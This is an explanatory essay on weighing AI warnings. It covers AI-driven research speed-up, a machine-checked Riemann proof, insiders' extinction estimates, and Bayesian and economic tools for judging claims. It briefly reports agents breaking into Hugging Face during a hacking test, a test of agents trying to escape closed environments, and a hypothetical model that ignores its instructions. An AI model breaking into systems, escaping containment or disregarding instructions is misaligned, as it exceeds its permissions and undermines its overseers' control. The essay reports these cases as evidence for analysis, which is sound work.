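METR published its own estimate of the speed-up on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* put Anthropic's pace that month at twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed with the estimate. They had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and had interviewed about fifteen employees. They had not tried the unreleased models themselves.

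The table compares the main figures for Anthropic. All of them describe a speed-up, but they measure different things.

| What it measures | Speed-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How productive staff felt with the best internal model, October 2026 | 12 times | Staff rated themselves in informal polls |
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | Counts the amount of code, whatever its quality |
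| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) | Covers tasks with clear answers |
| The same, with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well |
| The same, using every developer's models | 1.4 times | Other companies may tune models to benchmarks differently |

Anthropic itself warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The twelvefold figure from the staff polls is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take about half as long. Researchers still have to wait for training runs, and many of the ideas they test will fail.

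The benchmark estimates compare new growth with old growth, so they depend on the old rate. If Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the speed-up is 1.9 times. If poor early measurements missed some of the earlier progress and the true rate was 13.5 points, the speed-up is 1.4 times. METR considers this a possible reason why the estimate is lower when all developers are included. Another is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so its scores might reflect real ability better.

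Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that AI had let people try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program. In April, before METR's investigation, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People, rather than AI, had invented that technique. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training computation faster than before, but thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

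Helping researchers is also different from replacing them. METR tested six AI models on a public contest to make a small language model train faster. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain, much of it spent on ideas that failed. Each model had a budget of up to $10,000, but The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. Anthropic staff told METR that AI still mostly assisted people, with early signs of more independent work.

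Readers can't check the most important part of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where it had relied on redacted evidence, but could not describe it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same ones.

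METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Outsiders have an informed second opinion from people who saw much of the data and had no shares to sell, but they can't examine the evidence themselves.

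### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematics allowed a much better check. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of a standard formula that predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is wrong by only 38,262. The hypothesis guarantees that such errors stay within a known limit, however far anyone counts.

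Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical explanation. Outsiders could confirm the result without trusting him, because he had published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

Such a check can still mislead people, mainly if the code proves a different statement from the one its author claims or relies on an unproved assumption. The groups that maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, looked for both problems. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis. Several separately written programs then checked an exported copy of the proof, so that nothing in the original files could interfere.

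Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November the two groups certified that the statement and the proof were correct. They had checked about 17 million lines of code in a day. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of a broader version, on which many other results in number theory depend. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for solving the original problem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. People can therefore be very confident that the theorem is true before they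 know why.

OpenAI's September claim about the equations of fluid motion is less settled. The proof appears correct to mathematicians, but they have not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge, who had worked on related problems, was also at the centre of a dispute over credit for the result, in which OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that OpenAI's effort cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems.

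Anyone who suspects Anthropic of hype can download the code and check the Riemann proof, but the proof doesn't show how much Claude contributed. For that, outsiders rely on Alpöge, who says he steered the work towards the right approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. They also can't tell how many other famous problems the companies' models attempted without success. Still, the proof shows that a person working with an unreleased AI system could solve a problem that had been open for more than 160 years.

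### Coxon and Hubinger

The year's most widely read warning cannot be checked in the same way. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported 142 million views within about a day and a half.

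Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, agreed that AI could kill humanity. He put his personal odds of this happening in the decade to 2036 at over 10 per cent. Press accounts often combined his statement with Coxon's, but Coxon gave an earlier date and no probability.

Coxon gave up his job, and NDTV reported in September that he had left before his shares vested. Their value is not public, but Anthropic was about to become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Hubinger gave up less by making his statement. He kept his job, and his chief executive had already put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

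Insiders see things that the public can't. Axios points out that AI companies work with new models weeks before release and see early training data for future ones months ahead. METR's report supports this, as it identified three unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists their training runs as ending between July and October. Someone at Anthropic who says that the next models are much better may well know.

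Knowing about the next model helps much less in estimating the chance of extinction. Anthropic's staff had the company's internal data and still couldn't agree on how much of their own speed-up came from AI, a far easier question. Coxon's short time at the company also gave him no special knowledge of how governments, armies or rival companies would respond to a dangerous system.

An article in Prospect expressed dismay that so few journalists had asked where the claims came from. Most had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. At a briefing reported in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026), the computer scientist Senén Barro said there was no basis for claiming that an existential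 risk was imminent, though he thought AI's threat to computer security was already a clear concern. His statement doesn't directly contradict Hubinger's, because a danger can be real over ten years without being imminent.

Critics are right that no test supports the 10 per cent figure. Reaching such a number requires estimating at least three probabilities: that AI will become powerful enough to kill everyone, that people would then lose control of it, and that everyone would die as a result. If one researcher puts these at 60, 40 and 50 per cent, each assuming the one before, the combined chance is 12 per cent. A colleague who has seen the same models might agree on the 60 per cent but put the other two at 10 and 20 per cent, which gives 1.2 per cent.

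Benchmarks and METR's estimates are mainly evidence about the first judgement. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence about the second, and researchers are beginning to collect more. For example, Anthropic's Siren test measures whether agents try to escape from 26 closed environments when tempted. There is no safe way to test the third judgement.

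## How to judge a warning

Readers can judge a warning about AI better by weighing the evidence for each claim separately before deciding what to do. Many warnings combine claims that outsiders could test this month with claims that nobody can safely test. People who judge the whole warning at once may accept the untestable claims because the others held up, or reject solid test results because the rest sounds like science fiction.

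### Four claims in one warning

Suppose the head of an AI company says that its new model can break into corporate networks and sometimes ignores its instructions. She adds that criminals will have a similar model within a year, and that governments should therefore license such systems. Each of these four claims needs different evidence.

| Part of the warning | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
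| What the system can do now | Tests that it can pass or fail |
| What it tends to do | Counts of its behaviour over many runs, in conditions like ordinary use |
| What will follow | Measured trends, base rates, and forecasts by people with scored records |
| What people should do | The costs and benefits of each option, and a view about whose interests count |

One clear success can show that a system is able to do something, but measuring how often it tends to do it takes many runs. If testers watch 300 independent runs and see no disobedience, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the model disobeys less than 1 per cent of the time. But at just under 1 per cent, a model that carries out a million tasks each day would still disobey nearly 10,000 times daily. The testers' tasks may also be unlike ordinary work. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking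 test.

The forecast about criminals depends on things outside the model, such as how quickly other developers catch up and firms repair their software. The people who built the model may know less about these than a bank's head of security does.

Someone could accept all three factual claims and still oppose licensing because it would cost too much or protect large companies. A poor recommendation also doesn't refute the facts behind it. The blog Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) makes a similar point about a climate scientist who warned of rising seas. The reviewer thought he might be right about the danger but showed little expertise in how societies would deal with flooded cities.

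### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

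As an illustration, a reader might give odds of 1 to 4 that a new model can carry out long attacks on company networks. The company then says that it can. She thinks the company would say this 75 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent if it were false, so the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.25. Next, an outside institute tests the model, and it passes. A model with the ability would pass 80 per cent of the time and one without it 8 per cent, so the test result has a likelihood ratio of 10.

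| Stage | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | 0.25 | 20% |
| After the company's statement | 0.25 × 1.25 | 0.31 | 24% |
| After the outside test | 0.31 × 10 | 3.1 | 76% |

If the model had failed the test, the ratio would have been 20 per cent divided by 92 per cent, or about 0.22, and her estimate would have fallen to 6 per cent. The test was worth running because either result would have changed her estimate.

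The 76 per cent figure applies only to the ability the institute tested. Similarly, the British test of Claude Mythos Preview gave outsiders little evidence for Anthropic's separate claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two pieces of evidence could not both be wrong for the same reason. If the institute had only reread the company's records, an error in those records would have misled both, and the second ratio would be far below 10. Similarly, ten newspaper articles based on one press release add almost no evidence beyond the press release itself.

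The starting odds matter too. A reader who began at 1 to 99 would reach only 11 per cent after the same evidence. She might have good reason to start so low if most earlier claims of this kind had proved false, but she should be able to name those claims.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In a 1982 paper, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still inform a listener who knows less than the speaker and wants something slightly different.

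In a simple version of their model, a danger is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The listener wants to take precautions that match the danger, while the speaker wants precautions 0.1 higher. The speaker can't credibly give an exact figure, because he would always have a reason to add a little. At best, he can credibly send two messages, "low" for dangers below 0.3 and "high" for everything above. The cutoff is 0.3 because at that level of danger he would be equally happy with the listener's response to either message. If he wanted precautions at least 0.25 higher, nothing he said would tell the listener anything about the danger.

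In this model, the speaker's "high" is vague because it covers more than two-thirds of the scale, but his "low" is fairly precise. This fits the common-sense view that a statement against the speaker's interest deserves more attention. We learn more when a campaigner who usually raises the alarm offers reassurance, or when a chipmaker that usually reassures raises the alarm, than when either repeats the usual message.

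A costly signal is credible only if it requires a greater sacrifice from someone who is pretending than from someone who isn't. In 1973 Michael Spence explained how a degree could help employers identify able workers even if students learned nothing useful. This works if studying is so much harder for less able people that they don't find the degree worth the effort.

Suppose that pausing a risky training run costs a company $200 million and that a serious accident would cost it $2 billion. A company that sees a 20 per cent chance of an accident expects to save $400 million by pausing, so it pauses. A company that sees a 1 per cent chance expects to save only $20 million, so it would lose $180 million overall. Outsiders can therefore infer from a pause that the company sees the higher risk, unless the good publicity is worth more than $180 million. In that case both companies will pause,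 and outsiders can't tell them apart.

Resigning and giving up shares is evidence that an employee believes her own warning. If she expects AI to kill everyone within a few years, money she would receive later is worth less to her, whereas someone who was pretending would lose its full value. But a sacrifice like this is direct evidence only of what the person believes.

### Five checks, in order of weight

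1. *Outsiders have repeated the result.* This bears directly on whether the claim is true, whatever the speaker's motives. It is strongest when anyone can do it, for example by running a published mathematical proof through a program that checks every step. It is weaker when only one organisation has access and can't publish what it saw, as with METR's work at Anthropic.
2. *The claim is specific enough to fail.* If a claim fits every possible outcome, no outcome can support it. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on counter-terrorism, says in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* that people with sound warnings give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. The offer is worth little unless the experts receive enough data and make a real attempt.
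3. *The speaker has paid a price that a pretender would avoid.* This rules out some kinds of advertising, but it doesn't rule out honest mistakes.
4. *The speaker has a scored record.* A good record on similar questions is useful. It says much less about a different kind of question, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk.
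5. *People with opposed interests agree.* If a company, its main rival and its harshest critic all accept a claim, no single motive explains the agreement. They may still share a false assumption, as liberals and conservatives did when neither expected a reformer like Gorbachev.

The order of these checks is only a rule of thumb. A careless replication on three examples should count for less than a forecaster's record on several hundred similar questions. The checks also overlap, because outsiders can't replicate a claim that isn't specific.

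### A 10 per cent chance of extinction

We can't apply the calculation we used for the hacking claim to Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade, because we have no evidence comparable to the outside test. Nobody can run a trial of extinction, and there are no earlier civilisations like ours to provide a base rate.

The reader still knows that an informed person believes the figure. To see how much this should change her estimate, suppose she considers only two possible risks, 10 per cent and 1 per cent, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the higher one is correct. Her overall estimate is then 2.8 per cent. She is certain that the researcher is sincere. But she thinks 60 per cent of researchers like him would believe in a 10 per cent risk if it were real, and 50 per cent would believe in it even if the real risk were 1 per cent,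 because people who expect AI to become very powerful are more likely to choose this work.

The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises the chance that the higher figure is right from 20 to 23 per cent and her overall estimate from 2.8 to 3.1 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and someone who trusts insiders' judgement more could choose others. If only 20 per cent of researchers would be mistaken in this way, the ratio would be 3 and her estimate would reach 4.9 per cent.

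She has already assumed that he is sincere, so further proof of it wouldn't change her estimate. A reader who suspected him of lying would start with a ratio closer to 1, and a resignation or another personal sacrifice could raise it to 1.2 at most. Sincerity is stronger evidence when the claim is about hacking, because a sincere insider has probably watched the model succeed or fail.

If a dozen colleagues agree with a researcher's warning, a reader can't multiply the odds that it is right by 1.2 for each of them, because they have seen the same models and discussed the same arguments.

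The oncologist Vinay Prasad accepts that people who say AI might kill everyone, or that it will cure cancer in five years, are sincere, but he has heard many sincere predictions fail. He cites Francis Collins, the geneticist who led the Human Genome Project, who promised that by 2015 doctors would use genomics to choose the right blood-pressure pill for each patient. Prasad's examples show that eminent people who know a technology well can be wrong about what it will do and when. He picked the examples because the predictions failed, so they can't show how often medical promises come true.

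Tests can still improve parts of the estimate. The researcher in the earlier example multiplied three probabilities to reach 12 per cent, and one of them was a 40 per cent chance of losing control. If tests convinced him that this chance was 60 per cent, his estimate would rise to 18 per cent. He would still be guessing the chance that everyone would die after control was lost.

### The same checks for dismissals

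A sceptic who calls the risk of extinction negligible has no outside test to cite either, and needs to give reasons for such a low number. Prasad, for example, argues that an engineered virus could kill everyone only if it were both deadlier and more transmissible, and if evolution did not favour milder variants, the way it favoured Omicron over earlier forms of the coronavirus.

This argument is specific enough for virologists to examine, which counts in its favour, but one virus is weak evidence for a general rule. Even if he is right, he has addressed only one route to extinction. On nuclear weapons and smallpox, he writes that it is hard to know whether the chance is 10 per cent, 1 per cent or less than 0.00001 per cent. He is honest about his uncertainty, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the risk is negligible.

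Companies have often paid people to dismiss warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports that American experts warned in 1925 that lead in petrol would damage health. For decades afterwards, almost everything known about the subject came from the industry and researchers it sponsored. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists found that human activity had raised the lead in people's bodies to hundreds of times its pre-industrial level. The industry had called these raised levels normal. Makers of vinyl chloride, a chemical used in plastics, hid early evidence of harm from workers and regulators.

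A company that says its product is safe can also send a costly signal by accepting unlimited liability for a particular kind of harm. This would cost the company little if it was right and ruin it if it was wrong. It wouldn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, but it could work for break-ins and fraud.

### When a warning justifies action

People insure their houses without expecting a fire. In the same way, someone can doubt a warning and still have good reason to act on it. A precaution is worth taking if:

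probability of the danger × loss that the precaution would avoid > cost of the precaution

Scientists often demand strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* lists this as one source of resistance to precaution. That standard is reasonable for a textbook, but much weaker evidence can justify a cheap precaution. Rabi made a similar point about Fermi's 10 per cent estimate.

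Whether a 10 per cent chance is enough to justify acting depends on how much harm the event would do and how much it would cost to prevent. Suppose a hospital is warned of a 10 per cent chance of a cyberattack that would cost it $50 million. Repairs that would prevent the attack for $1 million are worthwhile, since the expected saving is $5 million. Disconnecting the hospital's computers would also prevent the attack, but at a cost of $20 million, this would be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack were above 40 per cent.

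The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows how hard it can be to estimate the terms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner describe how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill that January with a new strain resembling the 1918 flu, and one died. President Ford asked for $135 million to produce vaccine for the whole population. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, the programme was worth its planned price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 7 per cent.

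The pandemic never came. Doctors and nurses had vaccinated about 40 million Americans when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. Direct spending and lawsuits eventually cost governments roughly $225 million. Assuming the same avoidable loss, the programme would have been worth that cost only if the chance of a pandemic was above 11 per cent, and the money had protected only a fifth of the country's 200 million people.

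A 10 per cent chance of a pandemic would therefore have justified the plan but not its result. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs of a pandemic were clearer. That would have avoided the side effects, though others feared that distributing the vaccine would then take too long. When a danger is uncertain, a smaller first step that keeps later options open is often better than acting fully or doing nothing.

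Extinction would be so great a loss that even a small reduction in its risk can justify spending a lot of money. If each of the world's 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, a deliberately crude figure, a precaution that lowers the risk from 10 to 9.9 per cent is worth $8 trillion. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent, and also expects the precaution to remove a hundredth of it, should still value the precaution at $800 billion. People who disagree tenfold about the risk could therefore agree on many precautions, such as independent testing, if they think those would work at all.

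People often disagree about whether a precaution would reduce the risk from AI. If one company pauses and its rivals carry on, the risk may not change, or may rise if the rivals are less careful. A precaution that doesn't reduce the risk isn't worth taking, even if the risk is 50 per cent. A worldwide halt might do more, but some governments might cheat, and it would delay whatever medical and economic benefits AI would have brought. Knowing that the risk is estimated at 10 per cent is therefore not enough to decide whether a halt would be worthwhile.

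A well-known objection to multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses is that anyone who does it mechanically can be exploited by whoever makes the most extravagant claim. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger increases the reward until even a minute chance of receiving it seems worth more than the wallet.

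Limiting the size of the loss helps keep tiny probabilities from deciding the answer. With the crude figure above, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth only $8 million. But someone who counts all the people who might live in future could put the loss a million times higher, and the same reduction would then be worth $8 trillion. The answer would then depend on whether the reduction is one in a billion or one in a trillion, and nobody can tell those apart. A precaution could just as easily have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the disaster.

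The objection is a good reason to ignore campaigners who say that even the smallest chance of extinction justifies any sacrifice. It doesn't apply to someone who honestly estimates the risk at 10 per cent. That estimate lacks evidence, but even if a reader discounts it to 1 per cent, the risk is still far too large to ignore.

### How common are false alarms?

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) searched for cases in which governments had regulated dangers that didn't exist, a mistake that critics say precaution leads to. It found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, but only four met its definition: the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did much less damage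 than expected. Hansen and Tickner later presented the results for the European Environment Agency.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged some high-altitude forests. For another third, including the health effects of long-term mobile phone use, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real warnings that nobody acted on.

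Their count of four covers only mistaken regulations, so the number of mistaken warnings must be higher. They counted a case only if a government had regulated and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the danger wasn't real. They excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no government had restricted the vaccine. That claim was still a false alarm, and British parents who believed it stopped vaccinating their children.

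Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the reviewers classed some highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a statistical association as proof of cause or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a true value. If so, they may have missed false alarms, because their criteria could count a non-existent risk as real.

Neither side can give a false-alarm rate. The 88 cases came from people complaining about overreaction, and the agency's first volume of case studies on ignored warnings contained only dangers that proved real. The second volume adds more, including the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, where officials identified the disease in 1956 but the factory kept using the process responsible until 1968. Such cases show the harm that ignoring a warning can cause, but not how often warnings are right. To measure that, as with expert dismissals,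 researchers would need a full list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

### The year 2000 problem

Preventing a predicted harm can also hide the evidence that the warning was right. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so experts feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read the year as 1900 and fail. The United States spent about $100 billion to prevent this, and estimates of worldwide spending run as high as $500 billion. The date passed with only minor faults.

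The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the danger had been real and the spending necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the spending was wasted. A quiet New Year in a well-prepared country is about equally likely under either view (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), so we can't use it to decide between them.

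Countries that did little about Y2K provide better evidence. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, yet neither had serious trouble. The Senate committee found this "somewhat surprising" and suggested that these countries had made more repairs in the last two months than outsiders knew, had learned from those that started earlier, and had switched some systems to manual operation. Slate adds that America's systems were larger and more complex, and that Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. These points are reasonable, but they explain less about the countries that spent very little.

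Some useful evidence about the Y2K bug was available before 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machinery to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested 0.001 per cent. Quiggin also relies on the consultancy Gartner's forecast that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle later dates. Nobody had reported a failure in a critical system that year, so he thinks the best estimate for 2000 was that no critical systems would fail.

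Quiggin's estimate is a little too confident. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 was one, there was a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. Companies also had little reason to publicise their problems. In surveys before the New Year, more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already had a fault, but the public had heard about almost none of these faults.

Both sides had reputations at stake. The committee was judging a campaign it had supported, and Quiggin had publicly doubted the danger since 1998. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, Quiggin observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind. But he agrees that repairing critical systems that depended on exact dates was important, and he reports that the American government's own review accepted "fix on failure", or repairing faults only after they appear, as the right approach for small businesses. Because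 people on opposite sides accept these two points, they are probably the safest conclusions about the episode.

### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy tried to describe a reliable warner in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They call people whose accurate warnings are ignored "Cassandras", after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their cases include an accountant who warned about Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment fund and Ivor van Heerden, who said before Hurricane Katrina that New Orleans's flood defences were inadequate.

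They used these cases to derive a "Cassandra Coefficient", which Clarke summarises in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*. He lists its four headings for Big Think as the person giving the warning, the decision-makers, the issue and the critics. A warning scores higher if it comes from a recognised expert who uses data, and if people reject it for poor reasons, such as that nothing like it has happened before or that too many people share responsibility for acting.

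Several of these signs are worth looking for, but Clarke and Eddy found them by studying disasters that had already happened. People also tell cranks that nothing like what they predict has happened before, and the people saying so are usually right. A reader of the Gazette pointed out that he could start a blog for every major city and predict an economic collapse in each. He would be right about a few cities but deserve no credit for those predictions.

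Suppose that 20 of 1,000 warnings are correct, and that 90 per cent of the correct ones have the features Clarke and Eddy describe, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The features are useful, because correct warnings are three times as likely to have them (a likelihood ratio of 3). But 18 correct warnings and 294 incorrect ones will have them, so a warning with the features will be right only 6 per cent of the time. Someone who studied only the 20 correct warnings would find the features in 18 of them and overestimate how reliable the method is.

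Bayesian Investor, a reviewer who picks stocks for a living, tried Clarke and Eddy's criteria on the Madoff case. The person giving the warning scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the issue and the critics low, which would have made the warning a fairly low priority. The reviewer thought Clarke and Eddy would probably have scored the case differently, and such disagreement is a weakness in a method meant to guide officials. The reviewer also tried other warnings, including one about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s and the well-known joke about the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide (water), and the result each time was "maybe".

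Clarke and Eddy also applied their method to AI, using the warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the institute that became MIRI. They wrote that nearly every expert expected AI to begin rapidly improving itself, in an "intelligence explosion", within seventy years. Bayesian Investor replied that fewer than half did, and that Clarke and Eddy may have confused an intelligence explosion with human-level AI.
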